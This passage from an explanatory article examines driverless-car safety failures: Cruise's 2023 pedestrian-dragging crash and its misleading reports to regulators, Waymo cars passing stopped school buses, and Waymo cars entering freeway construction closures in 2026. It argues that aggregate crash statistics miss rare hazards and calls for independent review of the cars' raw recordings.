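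Each part of the situation is familiar, but the combination is very rare. According to an engineering analysis for Cruise, the software misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled over, as it was designed to do after one. The woman's legs were still in view of a side camera, but the software did not keep track of her. Pulling over is normally a way to reach a minimal risk condition, but in this case it caused harm. According to the analysis, an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

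Cruise estimated in its recall report that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver. At those rates, the chance of at least one such crash in that distance was between 5% and 39%, so a clean record up to that day would have been weak evidence that the software could handle one.

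California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, about two months after telling the company to halve its fleet. The agency found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the agency learned about the dragging from another government body. Cruise disputed this. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

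In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a crash like this one. In 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, before Cruise had returned to driverless service, so the new software was never tested under those conditions.

### Stopped school buses

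School buses are common, and every state requires drivers to stop for them because children cross in front of them. Waymo's problem with school buses, which involved no crash, arose from a rare combination of a stopped bus and new prediction software that led some cars to classify themselves as blocking a priority vehicle.

In September 2025, a bystander in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus as children got off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and Waymo identified the fault that same month. Austin's school district documented its 19 cases with cameras on its buses that record passing cars.

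Waymo had finished installing its fix by mid-November and then filed a recall. The fix did not end the illegal passes, at least at first. The district recorded more of them, and another in January 2026 led to the NTSB investigation. The cars could stop for most buses and still fail in some remaining variants, as Koopman's heavy-tail argument would predict if each repair covers only some of the cases.

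Human drivers pass stopped school buses too. American school transport officials estimate, by scaling up a one-day count, that this happens about 40 million times a year. Spread over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, that is roughly 12 illegal passes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would match Waymo's 19 cases in about 1.5 million miles, and Waymo's cars have driven 21 million miles in Austin since the service began. The figures are too crude for a proper comparison, because the district's cameras cover only its own buses and the 19 cases come from part of one school year. But Waymo's cars may well have broken this law less often per mile than people do.

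Regulators still had good reason to act, because American defect law doesn't let a good average excuse a known hazard.

### Closed freeway lanes

The 82% reduction doesn't cover freeways. Waymo leaves them out because its cars have driven too few miles there for a useful comparison, and the IIHS study also excluded them. Waymo was still carrying passengers on freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin in 2026.

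On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active freeway construction zones. Restrictions, corrective measures and a recall of nearly 4,000 cars followed, and Waymo later resumed freeway service. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another car appeared to try to pass a "traffic break", in which highway patrol cars slow or hold back the vehicles behind them.

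California's DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November. The agency told KQED that the freeway service was an "imminent hazard" because of "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). The order doesn't affect city streets and lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

Although the order applied only in California, Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was a reasonable precaution, because if the software can't recognise a closure near San Francisco, drivers and road workers in Phoenix face the same risk. Safety problems had already halted freeway rides in California once in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

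The measures taken after May didn't solve the problem. They may have reduced it, but nobody outside Waymo can tell, because the company hasn't published how many closures its cars handle correctly. Three failures in 3,000 closures would be a much better record than three in 30.

### Who found the problems first?

Two of the three cases caused no known injuries, and Waymo's total crash figures looked excellent throughout both. Those figures could hardly have revealed the problem. If one in every 1,000 illegal passes of a school bus injured a child, a hundred passes would add an average of 0.1 crashes to Waymo's total of 183.

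This record can be read as evidence that monitoring works. California acted six days after the November closure incident on the freeway, before anyone was hurt, and restricted only the part of the service that had failed. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation within weeks of the Atlanta video. Both responses show that a regulator can act on dangerous behaviour before it causes enough injuries to change an average.

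The other reading is that the public found the gaps first. A bystander's video and a school district's cameras exposed the school-bus problem, and a widely shared clip showed the car at the traffic break. Cruise's recordings captured the dragging, but they didn't help the DMV until it learned what they showed. Written crash reports are an unreliable substitute for recordings. Jang found that in at least 237 of 512 crashes where the official form named a police agency, the company's description didn't mention the police.

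Both readings are partly right, but the second is more worrying for people the software fails to detect. The known cases can't show what share of dangerous behaviour goes unnoticed. School buses have cameras, and road works have crews and police who can report a car that drives through, but when a car narrowly misses a wheelchair user on a quiet street, there is usually no camera, crew or police officer to record it.

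IIHS president David Harkey concluded that the present data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Requiring every company to report its miles would let regulators compare crash rates, but it wouldn't uncover near misses with people the software never detected. Someone independent of the software would have to review a random sample of the cars' raw recordings to find those.
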